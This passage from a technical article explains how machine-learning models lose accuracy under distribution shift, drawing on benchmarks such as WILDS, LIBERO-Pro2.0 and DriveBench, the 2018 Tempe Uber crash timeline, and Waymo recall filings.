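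Developers are not supposed to train on the benchmark's corruptions. Earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds, so a good score from such training would be weak evidence that the network could handle new corruptions. The rule works only if developers know what their training data contain, which became a problem once they began collecting images from the whole web.

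### Losses between hospitals, fields and cameras

Artificial corruptions may not represent the changes that models encounter in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. In one of them, Camelyon17, a model classifies small patches of tissue by whether they contain tumour. Its training images come from several hospitals and its test images from another, where staff stain and scan the tissue differently. Average accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the new hospital, compared with about 50% for guessing.

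Part of such a gap may arise because the new cases are harder for any model, as with the night-time pedestrian detectors. Where they could, Koh and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the test images the same and changing the training images. In one of their datasets, the task is to find heads of wheat in images of fields, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. A model trained partly on images from the test regions scored 63.3%, and a model trained without them scored 49.6%, so the missing coverage lowered the score by about 14 points.

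Koh and colleagues could not always make this comparison because it requires many labelled examples from the new conditions. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task and measure | What is new in the test | Familiar | New | Same test cases in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours (accuracy) | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | No |
| Identifying wild animals (F1 score, averaged over species) | Camera location | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
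| Finding wheat heads (accuracy, averaged over locations) | Region | 63.3 | 49.6 | Yes |
| Identifying genetic changes in cells (accuracy) | Batch of experiments | 39.8 | 29.9 | Yes |
| Classifying land use from satellites (accuracy in the worst region) | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | Yes |
| Completing program code (accuracy) | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 | No |

The largest gap in WILDS was 36 points, for a model that detects toxic comments. This is the difference between the model's average accuracy and its accuracy on comments about the demographic group on which it was least accurate. All the groups were present in the training data, so the gap measures uneven performance across groups rather than a drop on unfamiliar data.

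Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets because the losses were large. They also examined real shifts that caused little loss, such as restaurant reviews by new users and driving images from new places, but left them out. WILDS therefore can't show how often a change of conditions causes a large loss.

### Accuracy on the line

The rebuilt ImageNet test hardly changed the ranking of the models, and Miller and colleagues investigated how general that pattern is. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy after a shift against its accuracy on familiar data. They scaled both axes with the probit function, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%.

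For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when every point is exactly on the line, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on the rebuilt set and 0.984 for 162 models tested on the satellite images. Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Such a model improves under both conditions, by an amount its ordinary test score predicts, but still loses accuracy when the conditions change.

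The bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved allows much more variation than this. It limits how far accuracy can fall but does not say where in that range a model will land. Miller and colleagues explain how a line could arise with a simple theoretical case, in which the examples of two classes form clouds of points in d dimensions. The clouds have their centres at μ and −μ, and the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability

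A_P = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply μ by α and σ by γ, and also move the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

A_Q = Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖) )

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to θ, so the term with Δ almost disappears. That leaves

Φ⁻¹(A_Q) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(A_P)

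Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, so this is a straight line on the stretched axes, and the line is the same for every linear classifier. If α/γ is 0.7, for example, accuracy falls from 80% to about 72%, from 95% to 87.5%, and from 99% to about 95%.

The result assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the model. An attacker who studies the models before choosing Δ can break the pattern. Extra training data that contain information about Δ can also break it, and may put a model above the line.

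The line also does not hold for some natural shifts. On the hospital task, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate at the new one. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Test accuracy at the training hospitals was therefore almost useless for choosing among these models.

Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images gave another weak relation, with an R² of 0.44. Miller and colleagues' theory suggests this is because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, while ordinary random noise changes each pixel independently and so alters the statistical structure of the images. When the researchers used noise with the same correlations as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

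For many shifts, a better test score does mean better performance elsewhere, but a developer can't assume this, as the earlier comparison of detectors A and B showed. A developer who has results for several models on both sets of data can check whether the line holds for that shift, but the answer is poor evidence about other shifts.

### Effective robustness

A model can do better after a shift simply because it is more accurate everywhere. To separate this from any special resistance to the shift, researchers use effective robustness, a measure that Miller and colleagues credit to a 2020 paper by Taori and others. It is the height of a model above the line set by models trained only on the original data:

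effective robustness = A_Q(f) − L(A_P(f))

L(A_P(f)) is the accuracy that the line predicts after the shift for a model with f's ordinary test score.

For example, Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on the old test will score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one. If the model scores 72% instead, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A second model that scores 85% on the old test and 74% on the new one is more accurate on both tests, but its effective robustness is about zero because the line predicts 74.2% for it.

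For most uses, accuracy under the new conditions matters more than effective robustness (the height above the line), so a developer would choose the second model. Effective robustness is useful to researchers who want to know whether a method helps with the shift beyond improving the model in general. It has no clear meaning where the models' accuracies don't follow a line, as on the hospital task.

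Miller and colleagues used the line to test whether broader data help. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a specific task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the fine-tuned networks were more accurate before and after the shift, but stayed on the same line as networks trained on the task alone. On the wild animal photographs, the fine-tuned networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which may help with photographs from a new camera position but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

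Miller and colleagues also applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, which was possible because ImageNet includes all the CIFAR-10 classes. Nothing in these networks' training favoured the original test set over a rebuilt one, and they lost less accuracy than the line predicted. They still lost some, so training on the original data explains only part of the drop. Fine-tuning may also remove a benefit of broad training. Miller and colleagues mention concurrent work which found that networks gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning continued.

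### The dispute over web-scale training

The main evidence that scale solves the problem came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each possible class, so it needs no training on the benchmark's own labelled images. Radford, Kim and colleagues reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that CLIP matched ordinary ImageNet classifiers on the original photographs and did far better on sketches, artistic renderings and objects in unusual positions. On the line plots, it was well above models trained on ImageNet alone.

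CLIP's advantage varied between shifts. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, and both were only slightly above the line and were below the ImageNet networks used without fine-tuning.

The results on sketches also have a simpler explanation. Sketches are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web, so they may not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on web data. In terms of Miller and colleagues' theory, CLIP's training data may have contained information about the direction of the shift.

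Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They took LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed images that closely resembled the shifted test sets until the rest were no more similar to those sets than ImageNet's images are. They then retrained CLIP on the remaining images. Accuracy fell on some of the tests but stayed high overall, so close matches between training and test images could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

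Mayilvahanan and others went further in a 2024 paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by removing whole styles from the training data. They trained CLIP on photographs, with no drawings, paintings or other renditions. The resulting models did much worse on renditions than models whose training data included them. The researchers concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from examples of those styles in its training data.

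The two results are compatible. A drawing of a horse does not closely resemble a drawing of a teapot, so it could stay in the training data in the first experiment, but it may still help a model recognise drawings in general. CLIP benefited greatly from training on images in the same style as the test images, even though it did not need the test images themselves or close copies of them. A developer can't count on that benefit for a style that is missing from the web.

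ImageNet-C has the same weakness as a test of web-trained models. The web contains plenty of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so developers may unknowingly break the benchmark's rule against training on its corruptions. *LAION-C* (2025) replaces these corruptions with artificial distortions designed to be rare even in web-scale data. It also compares models with students who identified the distorted images in a laboratory. The distortions were difficult for many current models, but the best models matched or outperformed the best students.

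That result counts against the view that large models do well only under conditions they have already met, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would keep under another unfamiliar condition. The comparison with people applies only to identifying distorted pictures, a much narrower task than driving through snow or reading a scan from a new machine.

### Robot policies in 2026

A more recent test used robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many policies now score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 of them on altered versions of these tasks. Its 22 static shifts change something before the robot starts, such as the position of an object or camera, and its 20 runtime shifts do so while the robot is working.

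All 17 policies performed much worse when conditions shifted. Their success rates on the unaltered tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Static shifts lowered those rates by 25 to 42 percentage points (about 32 on average), and runtime shifts lowered them by 17 to 33 points (26.5 on average).

The researchers also noticed failures that resemble shortcuts. Some policies made grasping movements after the object was removed, moved to its usual position when it was somewhere else, or made almost the same movements when the instruction was meaningless. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that these observations alone do not prove that the policies had memorised their tasks.

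Success on the unaltered tasks did not reliably predict which policy would do better after a shift. A policy called FastWAM succeeded on 97.8% of the unaltered tasks, against 93.3% for π0.5, but under static shifts FastWAM fell to 55.9% and π0.5 to 66.7%. A small drop also does not guarantee a high success rate after a shift. π0 had the smallest average drop under static shifts, at 25.1 points, but it fell from 63.8% to 38.6%, the second-lowest success rate of all the policies.

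Policies failed far more often under combined shifts than under the same shifts one at a time. Five policies succeeded between 69.6% and 87.5% of the time under one static shift, and between 86.7% and 99.2% under another. If the two shifts caused failures independently, each policy's success rate under both would be the product of its two separate rates, which is between 63% and 87%, but the actual rates were 9% to 13%. This test used only eight tasks, and all five policies succeeded about one time in eight, so they may have been completing one task and failing the other seven. In that case, the combined rates could depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

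These results also show that progress on a familiar robustness benchmark may carry over very little to a new one. An earlier benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, had its own set of static shifts, and its developers fine-tuned a version of the policy OpenVLA-OFT on them. That version succeeded 59.2% of the time under the static shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, compared with 58.9% for the original OpenVLA-OFT.

Training on the kinds of change used in the test was much more effective. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on five kinds of change, with ten demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, then tested it on other tasks with the same changes. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tasks with an obstacle in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. When the camera had moved, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, while another policy, Cosmos Policy, reached 57.1%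 without the extra training. The fine-tuned model could therefore apply what it had learnt to new tasks, but some kinds of change remained difficult even after training on them.

All of these results come from simulation, so success rates on real robots could be higher or lower. Every average also depends on the mix of shifts tested.

### Medical imaging and language models

In medicine, the case for broader data has strengthened, though the gains are moderate. In *nnFoundation*, Ulrich Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained two foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They used 2.1 million three-dimensional scans from 125 sources, covering the whole body and many types of machine. They compared the models with earlier foundation models and with networks trained from scratch for each task.

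The better of the two outlined organs and tumours more accurately than nnU-Net, a method that trains a separate network for each dataset. It led by an average of 1.9 points on the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one from 0 to 100. None of the earlier foundation models in the comparison beat nnU-Net, although some had done well on narrower sets of tests. In classification, the gain over training from scratch was larger, at 8.3 points on a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

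These gains show that broad data make a better starting point for many medical tasks. But researchers adapted the models to the tasks before testing them, so the results do not show how much accuracy a model keeps at an unfamiliar hospital. A hospital with no labelled scans of its own cannot adapt a model this way. The results are therefore only indirectly relevant to the 23-point loss that Koh and colleagues measured when a tumour detector moved to a new hospital.

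With language models, it is often impossible to establish which conditions are new to the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that developers often do not disclose their training data. Training also has several stages that use different data, so a request may resemble the data from one stage but not another. If a model handles an unusual question well, an outsider may have no way to check whether its training data included something similar.

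Questions about recent events avoid this problem, because a model can't have learnt about an event that happened after its training data were collected. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* to compare ordinary chat models with versions trained further to reason step by step. They asked about events from 2023, which the training data could have covered, and from August to December 2025, which were too recent for any of the models to have learnt about. A well-behaved model would answer the 2023 questions and say that it did not know the answers to the later ones.

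Models fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning answered almost no questions from either period correctly. They refused 74% of the 2023 questions and 77% of the later ones. Their shift gap would be almost zero, but only because they were already failing on the familiar questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that further training can damage a model's general behaviour than that language models lose accuracy when the world changes.

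Wang and colleagues argue that some losses will remain no matter how much developers adjust a model. If the right answer depends on an event after training or on a private document, neither the model nor the question contains the necessary information. They extend the argument to exact calculations with long numbers, but that part is less certain because it rests mainly on experiments with existing networks. For recent facts, they propose letting the system search for information or use other outside tools, though they acknowledge that their formal proof that this helps is true by definition. The argument covers only failures caused by missing information, so it does not apply to a policy that reaches for an object's old position when its camera image already shows the new one.

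## Why does a self-driving car's perception break down in unfamiliar scenes?

A self-driving car has the same problems as an image classifier and two more. Its software usually works in stages, so a mistake at one stage is passed to the next, and the car may have only seconds to act. In some unfamiliar scenes, the sensors give too little information. In others, the car detects an object well enough but then misjudges what it is, where it is going or how to respond.

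### From sensors to steering

Many driving systems use three kinds of sensor. Cameras show colours, signs and traffic lights, but give distance only indirectly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. If a pulse returns after t seconds, the object is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Many such measurements make a three-dimensional map of nearby surfaces. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and measures speed well but shows an object's shape only coarsely.

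The traditional design passes this data through four stages. Detection finds objects and gives each one a position and a class, such as car or pedestrian. Tracking links detections of the same object over time, which gives its speed and direction. Prediction estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds, and planning sets the car's path and speed. Detection and tracking belong to perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the scene.

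Small errors can grow as they pass through these stages. Suppose a detector places a pedestrian 20 cm too far to the left, and half a second later 20 cm too far to the right. A tracker that relies on those two positions will get her sideways speed wrong by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 metres per second. A prediction three seconds ahead will then be wrong by 2.4 metres, enough to wrongly place her inside or outside the car's lane. Using more positions reduces the error, so trackers keep a history of where each object has been.

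### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, includes a detailed timeline of what the system recorded. Uber later changed this experimental software, so the crash is evidence of how a self-driving pipeline can fail, but not of how well self-driving cars drive in 2026.

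The road was dry and had street lighting. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor faults. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
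| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its class and tracking history. It generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, but treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. Because the class it gave a woman walking across the road kept changing, it treated her as a series of new objects that were either standing still or moving in the same direction as the car. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths crossed the car's. The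 system then planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking, but 0.3 seconds later it could no longer do so.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and even the correct class might not have been enough, because the system did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still have predicted a crossing from her measured movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes the wrong predictions to this design, which did not account for jaywalkers, and to the loss of tracking history. Training a model on data without jaywalkers would have a similar effect, although here the gap was in the system's design.

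An earlier correct prediction would have left enough room to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and 2.5 seconds before impact it was about 48 metres from the point of impact. When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

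The system then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do because it worried about false alarms. After that second, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. Its design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

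The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture, including how it assessed risks and supervised its operators. Uber had switched off another safeguard, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car stopped in time. The simulation is only weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual scenes, because Uber made the changes after studying this crash.

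The crash happened within the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system may operate. Uber allowed testing at night at up to 45 mph, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Driving a familiar road did not prepare the system for an event that its design had left out.

### Many rare scenes and a short list of objects

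Rare scenes can be common in total because there are so many kinds. If there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once per million miles on average, it will meet a rare scene about every 100 miles.

Self-driving cars can meet many kinds of rare scene, which together are called the long tail. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and each appears at random about once per million miles. If developers collect a million miles of driving, each kind has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of never appearing in their data. About 3,700 kinds will be missing, and a car in use will meet one of them roughly every 270 miles. With five million miles of data, only about 67 kinds will be missing, and the car will meet one about every 15,000 miles. Real progress would be slower, because some kinds are much rarer than others and one example may not be enough to learn from.

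In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the driving recorded by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, belongs to the "long tail" of rare scenes. They searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving for scenes such as people losing control of bicycles, animals on the road and abnormal roadworks. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers judged about 30% of that to be truly long-tail. This is about 0.03% of the total, or one mile in every 3,000. A large fleet would still meet such scenes regularly, though the estimate depends on Waymo's own definition of unusual and on where its cars drove.

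Some of these scenes include objects that the detector has no class for. A standard detector chooses from a fixed list of classes, and *RoboFusion* (2024) notes that nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, labels just ten. If a sofa appears in a training image without a label, ordinary training treats it as background, so the detector may learn to ignore sofas. If it detects one on the road, it can only assign the wrong class. The detection may still be enough for the car to stop, but the wrong class can also lead to a wrong prediction of the object's path, as happened in Tempe.

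*CODA* (2022) tested detectors on 1,500 real road scenes, chosen because they contained unusual objects from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. This measure is the share of objects a detector finds, averaged over stricter and looser standards for how closely it must outline them. A detector designed to find objects outside the classes it already knew also couldn't do so reliably. These results are old and come from deliberately difficult scenes, but they show that a high score on the usual ten classes is a poor guide to whether a detector will find a dog or a sofa in the road.

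Lidar partly solves this problem because a sofa reflects laser pulses whether or not the system can classify it. A planner can avoid occupied space without identifying the object there, as long as the software uses the data on which space is occupied.

### Weather and the limits of sensor fusion

Bad weather can remove information before detection begins. Particles scatter a wave strongly when they are at least about as large as its wavelength. Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is larger than the wavelengths of visible light and most lidar lasers but far smaller than the roughly four-millimetre waves of a typical car radar. Fog therefore affects cameras and lidar much more than radar.

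Lidar is also at a disadvantage in fog because its light has to travel out and back. In a fog that scatters away half the light every 50 metres, a quarter of the light from an object 100 metres away reaches a camera directly. A lidar pulse travels 200 metres to the object and back, so only a sixteenth is left, even before counting the weakening with distance that happens in clear air.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
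|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant objects lose contrast | Shorter range, and false points where droplets reflect the pulse | Little effect |
| Smoke | Hides objects behind it | Blocks pulses or returns false points | Little effect |
| Glare | Overexposes part of the image | Usually little effect, though direct sun adds noise | No direct effect |
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur and distort the image | Weaker reflections, and wet roads reflect pulses away from the sensor | Heavy rain weakens the signal |
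| Snow | Hides lane markings and reduces contrast | Flakes return false points | Falling snow has little effect, but wet snow on the sensor can block it |

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, helps most when the sensors fail under different conditions. Radar can detect a car that fog hides from the camera, and lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light. But sensors that fail in the same weather give less protection than you would expect from their separate error rates.

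Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 2% of objects in clear weather and 60% in fog, and 10% of driving is in fog. Each sensor then misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8% of objects overall. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same object only 0.6% of the time. But in fog they both miss it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, which raises the overall figure to about 3.6%. Combining the sensors roughly halves the miss rate, but a safety calculation that multiplied the two averages would underestimate the combined miss rate by a factor of six.

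Benchmarks test fusion by adding artificial damage to recorded sensor data. *RoboFusion* describes one by Dong and others that applies 27 kinds of lidar and camera corruption to the validation data but leaves the training data clean. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports results for a camera-and-lidar detector on the nuScenes version of this benchmark. The detector's mean average precision, which rewards finding objects without raising false alarms, fell from 69.75% to an average of 63.07%. Under simulated weather, it fell by less than 3 points.

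*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) found that camera detectors that did better on artificially corrupted images also did better in real rain, snow and fog, which suggests that artificial corruption is a useful test. However, an average over many corruptions can hide a bad result on one of them, and a detector that performs only slightly worse in simulated weather may still perform much worse in a more severe storm. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that severe weather can damage camera and lidar data at the same time, and includes tests with snow and fog in both.

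Good lidar data do not help if the rest of the system fails to use them. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) blocked a simulated road with a wall, which in four of five cases had a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The best four of the seven driving models in the wider benchmark succeeded almost every time without the wall and failed every time with it. One of those four, TransFuser++, had lidar, which could measure the distance to the wall regardless of the picture on it.

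### Do end-to-end models avoid these failures?

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* that errors build up between the stages of a traditional pipeline. This is one reason for interest in end-to-end models, which use a single trained system to turn sensor data into driving actions. Some build on vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, in the hope that this broader knowledge will help in rare scenes.

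A model that answers questions about driving may make little use of the camera image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption. Corrupting the images barely changed most models' scores but considerably reduced people's accuracy. On perception questions with three possible answers, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% of the time when the researchers replaced them with black ones. People scored 93.3% with clean images.

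The questions themselves contained clues, such as which camera had recorded an object and where it appeared in the picture. Common answers such as "going ahead" also gave models a good chance of being right without using the image. A model that relies on these shortcuts appears robust to fog because it hardly uses the image. Some models did rely on the images. The score of the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without them.

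Mammen and colleagues found that the effect of damaged images also depends on the questions. They tested five newer models, each with at most about ten billion parameters. On questions from French driving-theory tests, which also draw on general driving knowledge, glare barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy, from 55.8% to 56.4%. On questions about the objects in a scene, glare reduced its accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%. Fog reduced the same model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, and another model did slightly better with damaged images than with clean ones.

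Qwen's confidence gave little warning of its drop in accuracy. On the object questions, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points under glare. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare. In that case, a system that slowed down only when the model was unsure would have had no reason to slow down for the glare.

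Answering questions is still different from driving. Xu and colleagues collected 4,021 long-tail segments and set aside about half of them for training. In segments kept out of training, models have to plan the next five seconds, and the score compares each plan with three paths that human experts rated from 0 to 10. A plan close enough to one of these paths receives that path's rating, s. Further away, its score falls to

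s × 0.1^(m − 1)

where m is its distance from the path divided by the permitted distance, measured along or across the road, whichever gives the larger result. A plan 20% beyond the limit for a path rated 10 would score about 6.3. The best matching path counts, and the final score cannot fall below 4.

A simple model scored 7.14 on an internal test. Its score rose to 7.22 with training on the long-tail data, 7.30 with images from several cameras, and 7.39 when it considered several possible plans. These are small gains on a scale that effectively runs from 4 to 10, and a plan that turns the wrong way can still score 4. The measure allows for several good ways to handle a scene, but it doesn't show how often a model would crash or how much worse it does than in ordinary traffic.

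Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of simulated routes to measure that loss. Each pair had the same road and traffic, but one route added something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of the seven driving models they tested fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their rates on the familiar routes. The rate for SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. *BLUE* (2026) later did better than SimLingo on the unfamiliar routes, but reached only 59.0%.

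Better perception would not have prevented all of these failures. PlanT 2.0 gets the true positions of objects from the simulator without having to detect them, yet its success rate still fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. It did especially badly when vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road. In one blocked-road scene, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed. A rule-based program extended to cover the new scenes succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all of the scenes could be handled.

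In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real camera images. They inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into the path the recording car had taken, changing only the pixels of each object and its shadow, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes was a response to the object. An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images.

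All six driving models reacted weakly. With a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, the edited image raised the share of safe plans by at most 2.1 percentage points for four of them. Alpamayo 1.5 did best, with a rise of 35.7 points, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Excluding cases in which even hard braking could not have prevented a collision made little difference. Each test used only one four-second plan, but a car in use would keep updating its plan and might brake later, so these figures are not crash rates.

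The two Alpamayo models also produce written reasoning, and they often mentioned an inserted pedestrian but failed to plan accordingly. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that such mismatches between stated and planned actions were widespread in rare scenes. The models' descriptions of inserted cars were often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%, perhaps because vehicles ahead were usually moving in their training data.

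A wrong action can put the car in another unfamiliar scene. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports that its driving model may not recover safely after an early or aggressive lane change, probably because its training data came mostly from expert drivers, who seldom get into such positions and so provide few examples of recovering from them.

Theodoridis and colleagues corrected some of the weak reactions with brief extra training. They trained one model, ReCogDrive, on edited scenes that required hard braking, and adjusted only the part that produces its planned path. The model then braked much more reliably, including for new objects and in unedited scenes, with little harm to its ordinary driving. Since the rest of the network did not change, it must already have been extracting enough information about the hazards for the model to brake.

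## What do recalls and investigations of driving systems show?

Cars on public roads have failed to react to hazards, much as the driving models did in Theodoridis and colleagues' tests. In several cases that US regulators have recorded, a car detected a hazard but drove on. In others, it seems never to have recognised the hazard. Most of these cases involve Waymo, but it also leads the American market for driverless taxis, so its many recalls do not show that its cars are worse than its competitors'.

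In a safety recall, a manufacturer formally corrects a safety defect. For driving software, the correction is often a remote update, which the company can install without taking the cars out of service for long. Companies fill in a form to report recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty in its filings on floods, construction zones and school buses, though it explained the school-bus failure elsewhere on the form.

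To establish that distribution shift caused a failure in an unusual scene, we would need to know how rare such scenes were in the training data, and preferably whether a system trained on more of them would have avoided the failure. Waymo included neither in these three filings.

### Hazards that the cars detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its system detected flood water that the car might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

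The system detected the water. It may have underestimated the depth, which is hard to judge from the surface, or the planner may have treated deep water as something to cross slowly. Waymo described the defect only as slowing without stopping on faster roads. Floods on such roads are rare and may have been scarce in the training data, but a badly chosen planning rule would cause the same failure even in a system trained on thousands of floods.

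In the school-bus failures, Waymo's cars also responded correctly at first, slowing or stopping, but then moved off too early. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the failures to a conflict between two parts of its software. An older feature keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 added a new method of predicting what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then made the car drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

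The distribution shift occurred inside the system, when the older feature began to receive different predictions than before. Outside it, the buses and the traffic laws had not changed. More training images of school buses might not have prevented the failure.

An incident in Atlanta may have had another cause. A Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm while students were getting off, which led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025. In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, a Waymo spokesperson said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach. If so, the car lacked information it needed, regardless of what was in its training data.

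The motoring site AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026, based on Waymo's filing for recall 26E087. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

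The officer's instruction still applied when the Waymo car could no longer see him, but the car failed to use it. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The Uber system in Tempe similarly failed to use information it had received a few seconds earlier, because it discarded a pedestrian's previous positions whenever it changed its classification of her.

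### Construction zones

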